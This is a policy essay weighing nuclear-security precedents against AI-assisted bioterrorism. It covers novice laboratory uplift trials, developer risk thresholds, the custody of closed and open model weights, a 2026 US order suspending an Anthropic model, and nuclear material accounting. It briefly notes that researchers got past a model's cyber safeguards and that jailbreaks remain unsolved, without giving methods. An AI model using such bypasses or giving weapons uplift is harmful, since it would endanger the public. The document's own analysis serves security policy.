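|---|---|
| No AI help | 3% |
| AI helps with two steps | 7% |
| One AI model disappears, but an equally good one remains | 7% |
| All AI help disappears | 3% |
| An indispensable input disappears | 0% |

In this example, AI more than doubles the attacker's chance of success, from 3 percent to 7, so a government would have good reason to worry about it. But removing all AI help would only return the chance to 3 percent, and removing one of several similar models would not lower it at all. If the remaining model is slightly worse and raises the chance of success at each of the two steps to 70 percent, the overall chance falls only to 6 percent.

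In the same calculation, even perfect AI help with two steps gives the attacker only a 12.5 percent chance of success, because the other three steps are as hard as before. The claim that the need for hands-on skill protects us from people who have only a chatbot rests on this arithmetic.

The effects of controls on contributing inputs multiply in the same way, which favours the defenders. If other measures cut the chance of completing each of the three remaining steps from 50 percent to 25, the chance of success for an attacker with AI help falls from 7 percent to below 1. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, think no single safeguard will be enough and recommend several layers, including limits on access, screening of precursors and detection of misuse. Defence in layers is a reasonable substitute for controlling a necessary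 input, but it requires many organisations to do their part, whereas nuclear material security required guards at a known list of buildings.

Unlike the attacker in the example, real attackers can try again, and they differ in skill. With two attempts at every step, the novice's chance of success rises to about 24 percent without AI and 37 percent with it. A group that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance overall, and AI that raises two of the steps to 95 percent brings this to 66 percent. That gain is proportionally much smaller than the novice's in the example, but larger in absolute terms, at about seven percentage points compared with four. Tests on beginners therefore can't settle how much AI would help trained people.

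### The laboratory trial of novices

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

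The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

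The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the range was 0.69 to 2.35.

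These ranges are wide enough to fit very different views of the danger. In the invented example above, AI more than doubled an attacker's chance, from 3 percent to 7, and an effect of that size would fall inside the range for the core tasks. A small harmful effect, in which AI misled people more often than it helped, would also fall inside it. The trial makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement for beginners with mid-2025 models look unlikely, but its results are consistent with both a doubling and no effect.

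Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They acknowledge that, because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Participants received a working laboratory and supplies, did the tasks separately, and never had to acquire materials or keep their work secret, all of which made success easier than it would be for a terrorist. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, which may have limited how much AI helped them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, though the funders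 had no authority over the design.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The growing confidence among people who could not use AI is a reason to be cautious about surveys of opinion on AI and bioterrorism.

In a companion survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records also expected more people to succeed than did, predicting that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Respondents also thought that if a future trial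 found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they expected most other obstacles to remain.

### Tests with newer models

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The newer evidence comes from computer-based work, a re-examination of the 2025 trial, and AI developers' tests of their own products.

AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article. The review cites *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity.

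AI models' high scores on tests of knowledge had raised expectations before the laboratory trial. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most of the AI group still failed, although they had access to models of that generation.

A lack of hands-on skill may account for only part of the failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity group SecureBio, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at how people chose the components for one of the tasks, a step that could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right components,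 but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right components with the right method, and 12 of those completed the task.

Up to 41 percent of the people who had a workable plan managed the hands-on part, compared with 21 percent on the original count. This probably overstates what an average participant could do, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the models' bad advice seems to have ruined some participants' chance of success. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and that the older models did much worse on badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find larger gains. That is reasonable, but better answers from a model are not yet evidence that beginners can complete the task.

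Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that security experts rely too much on beginners' inexperience as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down. They say a person can learn some of it, such as basic manual techniques, in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

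The 2025 trial gives some support to both sides of this argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But after eight weeks of four-hour sessions, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory, only nine of 153 people had completed the core tasks.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which tested models from 2024, had already warned that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work and built a bomb in 2011. His case weakens the claim that amateurs always fail in the lab. However, he had no chatbot, so it also illustrates why AI is a contributing input rather than a necessary one.

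### Developers' biological thresholds

AI developers set thresholds at which a model's abilities require stronger protection, and they publish their judgements in documents called system cards. In 2024 Anthropic found no evidence that its Claude models helped in a small experiment with basic laboratory procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet.

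Anthropic responded in May 2025 by applying its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to pursue such weapons. This was a precaution and does not show that such people would succeed. Último Segundo notes that a real attempt would also require practical knowledge, materials and persistence.

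By 2026 Anthropic was making stronger claims. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also concludes that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, which an Anthropic risk report treats as a separate threat. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5 as able to give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The company had at first redirected almost all biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

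If the claim about Fable 5 is right, the model was hard to replace in the summer of 2026, and controlling it was more useful than controlling one of several equally capable models would have been. That advantage lasts only until another developer offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. The claim also comes from Anthropic's own assessments. The company has a commercial reason to play down the danger and a reputational reason to appear responsible, so outsiders can't infer from its motives which way its judgement might lean.

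The June statement is about "well-resourced" actors, who least resemble the participants in the laboratory trial. A state programme fits that description, and a few unusually wealthy terrorist groups might, but most terrorists do not. The system card and the trial can therefore both be right, but neither covers a terrorist with some training and a modest budget, whom the argument from nuclear security is mostly about.

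### Who thinks the risk is small

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the effect of models such as Claude on today's biosecurity risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on a New York Times analysis. He thinks this could change as developers build models specifically for biology. In an early example reported by Hindustan Times, Stanford and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. This fits Endy's view that specialised tools matter more than chatbots, but it does not show how much they would help an amateur, because the scientists had expertise and laboratories that a terrorist would lack.

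Other sceptics think existing protections are adequate. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that quite a few scientists hold this view. AI Frontiers' commentary takes the risk seriously but says it is uncertain whether the risk is real or hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI* finds no public evidence that an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own over many steps, has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. It calls the danger serious but prospective.

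The absence of such a case is only weak reassurance, because the tools are new and a successful attack would be rare even if AI doubled its likelihood. But it means that people who fear a large effect are relying on tests and reasoning, whereas everyone had seen what nuclear weapons could do.

The closest thing to a record of misuse concerns trained researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved its strongest models. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies of research that could have helped develop biological weapons, after which the company banned accounts. According to Enikos, some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad.

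The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company did not name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders cannot judge whether the work was hostile. This would be hard even with full information, because scientists who develop vaccines may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. If the reports are accurate, the first people to try were much closer to Endy's specialists than to the novices in the Massachusetts trial. Some of them also appear to have worked for governments, which is a problem for an argument that relies on governments uniting against non-state actors.

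### Do Washington and Beijing see the same threat?

In the nuclear case, the two sides agreed on what thieves could do with enough plutonium and what a stolen bomb would do to a city, even when they disagreed about whether thieves could get the plutonium. Governments have no such common starting point in the evidence on AI, so what each of them believes matters more.

American officials have focused heavily on states. Anthropic's August post quotes the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, in which the intelligence agencies warn that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An official who suspects foreign laboratories will treat a proposal for joint biosecurity work more cautiously than one who worries only about terrorists. Officials can hold both concerns at once, as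 they did when they paid to guard Russian uranium while still planning for war with Russia.

Chinese policy covers deliberate attacks but has given more attention to natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, because of the SARS epidemic of 2003 and then COVID-19. China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 includes provisions against bioterrorism alongside rules on infectious disease, biotechnology research and invasive species. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Official documents on both sides therefore mention the danger, though they probably don't give it the same priority.

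Chinese and American AI laboratories are closer together on this risk than their governments are. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, a July 2026 paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, warns that models' growing biological abilities may outpace current safeguards. It calls for stronger testing and better DNA synthesis screening, and its first page could almost have come from an American developer. Besides testing models with questions and answers, the researchers had some of the models' designs made and checked in a laboratory. This measures what a model can produce with expert help, not what a terrorist could do with it.

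Experts in the Track II dialogue also describe a common danger, and some state it more strongly than the evidence supports. Chan writes that AI can help unsophisticated groups to develop biological weapons "at an expert level", but hardly anyone in the 2025 trial came near that standard, with or without AI. Qi Haotian names biosecurity misuse and cyber intrusion as specific problems on which the two countries could begin.

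Zheng writes that the two countries have "highly overlapping threat perceptions", but also gives "differing threat perceptions" as one reason the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Both statements can be true if the first refers to misuse by terrorists and the second to AI in general, where each government also sees the other's progress as a threat. But Zheng cites no official statements as evidence of the overlap. His confidence may reflect the views of people who attend such dialogues, who are more likely than their governments to think that cooperation is worthwhile.

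The evidence suggests that specialists in the two countries agree about the direction of the danger and that neither government denies it. It does not show that senior officials in both capitals consider AI-enabled bioterrorism important enough to spend money or give up an advantage to prevent it. Nuclear terrorism did get that priority, at least in Washington, where Congress funded Russian nuclear security year after year.

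### Cooperating on a plausible risk

Supporters of cooperation can reply that this uncertainty matters little, because governments insure against dangers they cannot prove. The nuclear record supports them, since every reported theft from Russian sites in the 1990s involved far less material than a bomb needs, and the United States paid for fences anyway. Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, makes this argument about AI in the brief *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. He grants that biological design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens that are dangerous at scale, but he thinks the United States and China should agree on common rules before the tools can. Britain has acted on similar reasoning, with £100 million of public money for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times.

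This reply is right about the decision to begin. Two governments can compare their tests without agreeing on whether AI multiplies a novice's chances by 1.4 or by 5, and waiting for an attack to settle the matter would be foolish. The reply is less helpful when a measure becomes burdensome, because a government that believes in a fivefold increase will accept restrictions on its AI companies that a government expecting a small one will refuse. In Russia, people were unsure whether thieves would reach the nuclear material, but they knew that a bomb required it.

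Even if both governments worry about AI, it remains a contributing input to an attack, not a necessary one. Suppose both became convinced that AI doubles the chance of a biological attack. If only the United States restricted its models while equally capable Chinese models stayed open to everyone, the attacker in the worked example would still have the 7 percent chance. The same would be true if only China restricted its models. The chance would fall back to 3 percent only if both countries acted.

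This gives the two countries a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on locking up a scarce material. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models, so together they could remove most of the substitutes. This reason is less secure than the one uranium gave, because the benefit shrinks as soon as a developer in a third country catches up or someone keeps a copy of an older model that is good enough. Even if cooperation works perfectly, the attacker still has whatever chance he had before AI.

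## Who holds the dangerous item

Even a contributing input can be worth securing if somebody is able to secure it. For nuclear material in Russia, that was the director of an institute or the commander of a storage site, and the government could order either of them to fit better locks. A clear custodian can be identified by others, possesses the item, can keep other people from getting it, and answers to a state. Someone who has put a file on the internet may be identifiable and answer to a state, but is useless as a custodian because strangers already have the file.

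### The few holders of fissile material

At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Russia, the United States, Britain and France own about 95 percent of the combined total, including nearly nine-tenths of the plutonium. Russia has about 680 tonnes of the uranium and the United States 476, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. China has about 17 tonnes of the two materials together, or 1 percent.

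The owner and the custodian of nuclear material are sometimes different. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium but keeps 35.8 tonnes of it in Britain and France. It is still clear who must guard the plutonium, because each tonne is at one site and each site has an operator.

Outsiders know who holds fissile material much better than they know how much each holder has. SIPRI estimates that Russia has 672 tonnes of uranium in weapons or available for them, give or take 120 tonnes. China's last report on its civilian plutonium covered its stock at the end of 2016, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Less than a tenth of the world's fissile material is under international safeguards or monitoring, and the custodians of the rest answer only to their own governments.

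Two legal instruments require governments to make those custodians do their job. The older one, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, originally covered nuclear material for peaceful use only during international transport, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Its member states agreed to widen it in July 2005, and the amendment took effect in May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). States that have joined the amended convention must also protect this material in domestic use, storage and transport. The UN's *Amendments to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (2005)* (2015) adds that they must cooperate to find and recover stolen material.

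The convention is the best-known treaty on guarding fissile material, but it still applies only to peaceful material. It therefore leaves out more than two-thirds of the world's stock, which is in weapons or available for them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to account for, secure and physically protect items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to police its borders against trafficking. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all members. But the measures need only be "appropriate" and "effective", and each government largely decides what that means. Chatham House expected the resolution's effect to depend on whether the Council's monitoring committee and supportive states could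 get it implemented around the world.

Civilian research reactors are the main exception to this pattern. In 2016 the National Academies counted 74 that used highly enriched uranium, had it on site or planned to use it (Dalton, 2016, *HEU ‘Minimisation Programme’ Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report*). Russia had more than 40 percent of the reactors fuelled with it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The number has fallen since. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes the latest conversion, at Kyoto University. A university is easy to identify and answers to a state, but it is worse than an army at keeping people out because much of its purpose is to be open to them.

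Weak custodians can also keep material for decades. In 2026, American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff removed about 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a Venezuelan reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The material had no use during that time but still needed guarding. Once the governments acted, the team removed the danger from the country by packing the fuel into a cask and shipping it out.

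War and policy can also disrupt custody of nuclear material. In May 2025, the IAEA counted 408.6 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and by March 2026 SIPRI was listing the material as unsafeguarded. In May 2025, the US government ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry, so private companies could come to hold it.

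### Who can keep an AI model from others

On the AI side, possession depends mainly on whether the developer has published the item.

| Item | Who has it | Can the holder keep others out? | Can a state take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | States and their institutes | Yes, with guards and locks | Yes, if it can find the material |
| Closed AI model | The developer and its cloud providers | Yes for the weights, imperfectly for dangerous answers | Yes, by ending access |
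| Open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded it | No | No |
| Biological design tool published by a university | Anyone who has downloaded it | No | No |
| Published biological knowledge | Readers and libraries | No | No |

A company that keeps its model weights private has all four features of a custodian. It can withdraw the model, and it has offices where officials can deliver an order. But its custody differs from that of a uranium store in two ways.

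The AI company is guarding a file of model weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original intact. Material accounting detects uranium theft by finding that some is missing, but an inventory would not reveal that weights had been copied. The thief could then make many more copies. The duty to recover stolen material makes sense for uranium but little sense for weights, because even if police seized one copy, nobody could be sure it was the only one.

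The company also lets outsiders use the model every day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses, to block harmful ones. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques that get round such protections. The custodian of a closed model can therefore reliably keep people from getting the weights, but can much less reliably keep them from using some of the model's capabilities.

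The developer of an open-weight model has custody of it only until release. People can then download the weights from a hosting site and run the model on machines where the developer can't monitor its use, refuse requests or close accounts. If someone later discovers that the model gives serious help with biological weapons, the developer can take down the page and the hosting site can delete the file, but people will still have the copies they downloaded. A government could make it a crime to keep one, but it would have to find them, and the files fit on a hard drive and, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation.

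Goldsmith writes that the risks of open-source AI in biology "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all". He describes communities that work under pseudonyms on a few central platforms, without formal oversight, and points out that nobody can search the whole internet for what they produce. Companies own these platforms and the data centres where people rent the powerful computers that the largest open models need, and some of them could watch for misuse. But each company controls only its own service, and an open model doesn't depend on any one of them.

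How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. More recent scores show a substantial gap in general ability. In late September 2026, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A gap in points does not convert directly into months, and neither measure is about biology.

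Xiaomi's nearest open-weight rivals on that index, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese, while American companies make most of the strongest closed models. The US government therefore has more direct authority over whom companies may serve, and the Chinese government has more over what companies publish. Both governments have their own reasons to want successful open models.

The gap can close faster in one field than a general index suggests. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks around when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. If the same happened in biology, whoever held the best closed model would be guarding a capability that anyone could download elsewhere.

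### Design tools and published science

Many biological design tools come from universities and research institutes, where good practice includes publishing the code and weights so that other scientists can check the results and build on them. The Arc Institute in California, for example, published its genome model Evo 2 openly in 2025, after excluding viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. The institute could take that precaution because it alone controlled the model before publication, but afterward it had no more control over the model than any other user.

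These tools tend to be smaller than chatbots, so their users have less need of a large data centre, and fewer companies stand between them and the tool. The university is only one of several bodies involved. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, stresses that models, datasets, researchers and cloud services all cross borders, and that companies and individual developers often work in the space between state regulation and private use. He concludes that commitments between governments will not be enough without companies and research institutions, and suggests the professional networks that detect disease outbreaks as a partial model. Goldsmith notes that model designs and biological data are also freely available, so they would remain available even if a finished tool were withdrawn.

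Published knowledge has the weakest custodians. Authors and journals control a paper until it appears, and governments have occasionally tried to intervene before then. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods of two studies of a dangerous virus. The board accepted revised versions a few months later, and the journals published them in 2012. Nobody has a comparable chance to restrict a textbook published twenty years ago.

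The main objection to the nuclear comparison is that biology has no guarded store of material, although companies that make DNA to order are identifiable holders of something an attacker may want. The spread of knowledge is a weaker objection, because nobody controlled what people knew about nuclear weapon design either.

### Is any part of AI like plutonium?

Economists call a good excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. According to an AI Frontiers article, plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, but no input to AI is. The article describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, a group of sellers that supplies nuclear materials to some customers and refuses others. Such a cartel can last only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

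Chips are the closest AI counterpart to nuclear material. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates their design. The article expects smuggling, competition, better algorithms and good open models to weaken control over chips. Open models would do so because states that can use them have less need to stockpile chips.

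Advanced chips have fewer producers than enriched uranium, so by that measure alone they look easier to restrict. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* lists fourteen countries with enrichment plants, among them Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. But weapons-grade uranium mostly stays under guard with the state that made it, whereas chips go to thousands of data centres, where nearly everyone who uses them has an ordinary commercial purpose.

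Chips are also the wrong thing to compare with uranium if the worry is terrorism, because they resemble the enrichment plant. A terrorist who downloads a finished model does not need the chips that trained it, just as a thief who steals enriched uranium does not need the plant that enriched it. Restricting chips may slow a rival state's AI programme, which is the aim of non-proliferation, but it does nothing about models that already exist.

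Model weights that a developer has not released pass the test much better. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, hold the files, and for a while nobody else has an equivalent. The AI Frontiers article gives this case little attention. It correctly says that companies want to make their models widely available to profit from them, but a company can sell access to millions of people without giving any of them the weights.

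The article also contrasts AI knowledge, which anyone can copy, with nuclear raw materials, which are finite. This compares the part of AI that spreads most easily with the part of nuclear technology that spreads least easily. Bomb designs can also be copied, while a cluster of a hundred thousand chips cannot. Comparing unreleased model weights with plutonium would be fairer, and would show that the advantage of holding the weights expires, which the article mentions only in connection with export controls. Plutonium in a vault will be as useful to a terrorist in fifty years as it is now, and as hard to replace, but a leading model's weights may go from irreplaceable to ordinary in less than a year.

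According to the article, export controls give the controlling country a window of time, and the policy question is how to use it. Custody of frontier weights seems to offer the same thing. If only a known company has a dangerous capability for a few months, governments have time to test it and to warn the companies and laboratories that an attacker might approach. This is much less than the permanent barrier that plutonium provides, and it lasts only as long as the company's lead.

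The article's last distinction, between binary and continuous value, also affects custodians. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. A nuclear custodian who loses enough material for one bomb has failed completely, but when an AI developer loses control of a model, the harm depends on how much better that model is than those already available, and it could be very small. For the same reason, governments can't set a threshold below which they need not worry.

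### Making a custodian by law

Some custodians exist only because a law created them. Environmental laws, for example, made factories responsible for many kinds of industrial waste that nobody had previously had to answer for. A state could try to assign responsibility for AI in the same way.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, bars states from supporting non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. It also requires states to control "related materials", which it defines to include equipment and technology on national control lists. If a government listed the weights of certain AI models because they could help to develop a biological weapon, it could argue that the resolution requires it to secure them. Neither the United States nor China would need a new treaty to begin securing weights this way.

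The argument is limited because the resolution's duties suit objects that somebody can count in storage or stop at a border. A law can hold a company responsible for model weights it still has and forbid it to publish them, but it can't give anyone sole control of weights that millions of people have already copied.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department relied on national security export controls, and the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access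 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the department sent the order.

Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that evening. Its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 percent of cases. The letter ending the restrictions, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), withdrew the licence requirement for exports and "deemed" exports, the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

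The cause was a cybersecurity problem, not a biological one. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the problem as minor.

The legal basis is uncertain for the same reason. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has done this fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth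 of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. It also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

The episode was in some ways an encouraging test of custody. The government knew whom to write to, the company obeyed within hours, and the company could reverse the step when the government changed its mind. No letter could have recalled an open-weight model that had been public for three days. But the order was poorly targeted against terrorists because it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they intend harm. If the company had been able to check passports, an American with bad intentions would have kept his access.

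The larger problem was that other models could do the same things. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. For the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. These included Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is beyond the reach of an American export control order. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took a custodian's product off the market for more than two weeks without making the capability any less available. The result might be different for biology, where Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could offer a malicious actor things unavailable elsewhere.

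### What Washington and Beijing could order now

Both governments could tell their own companies to guard unreleased weights against theft, to test each model for biological risk before selling access, and to suspend a model that fails. The June order is evidence that Washington can suspend a model quickly. China has required many public AI services to file with its internet regulator since 2023, so its officials already have a list of companies to instruct. Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for deployed models, including limits on answers about biology. He wants to prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user looks for whichever country's system has the loosest rules.

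An order not to publish weights would be harder to impose, especially in the United States. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An American ban on publication would probably also face a free-speech challenge. Beijing has fewer legal obstacles, and since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, a Chinese order would have a greater effect on what people can download next year.

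Governments have a gentler option for universities because they pay for much of the research. They could require, as a condition of a grant, that the developers of a high-risk design tool keep the weights and give access to scientists who identify themselves. The university would then remain a custodian, much like one that runs a research reactor. The arrangement would not cover a tool that a laboratory in a third country had already published.

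Neither government can recall the open models and design tools that people have already downloaded, so Goldsmith proposes watching for people who might misuse them. He wants the United States to build an intelligence capability that monitors open forums and hidden parts of the internet for signs of harmful work with open biological models, and to be willing to exchange some of the results with China. This is ordinary counterterrorism, which depends on noticing the attacker rather than controlling the item. Zheng Lefeng's doubt about counterterrorism applies here, because a few people working with a model on their own computer may never post anything for an analyst to find.

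## How each side could check the other's progress

If Washington and Beijing both ordered their companies and laboratories to take precautions against terrorists, each would want to know whether the other's order had changed anything. In the nuclear case, officials could partly answer that by weighing material and visiting buildings, which helps explain why the precedent appeals to people who want cooperation on AI.

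### Kilograms, buildings and reactors

American officials reported progress mainly as kilograms of material removed, buildings upgraded and reactors converted. Removal is the easiest to check, because the sender and the receiver both measure the material. If the sender records 100 kilograms and the receiver finds 95, someone has to explain the 5-kilogram gap, which the IAEA calls a shipper/receiver difference. The uranium that left Kazakhstan in 1994 went to the United States, so the Americans could weigh it themselves.

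A converted reactor is nearly as easy to check. Once the operator has loaded low-enriched fuel and returned the old core to its supplier, as happened in Ghana and Nigeria, the site has nothing worth stealing for a bomb, and a visiting inspector can confirm this with instruments.

A visitor to a building with upgraded security can see that a window has been bricked up, but not whether the guards switch off the alarm after he leaves. Russia also kept Americans out of some of the most important plants, so they could not check even the physical upgrades there.

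None of these figures shows how much material a site originally had, or whether some disappeared before the site was fenced. Determining either requires material accounting.

### The material balance

At regular intervals the operator of a nuclear site measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

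A plant that starts the year with 300 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 500, ships 480 and finds 315 at the end has 5 kilograms unaccounted for. For separate items, such as fuel rods, the IAEA expects this difference to be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. For powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero even if everyone is honest. Weighing and sampling introduce errors, some material stays in the pipes, and a plant can appear to have gained plutonium.

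The IAEA judges the seriousness of a loss by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. These figures differ from the critical mass, the least that will sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for material that a bomb-maker would waste in manufacturing.

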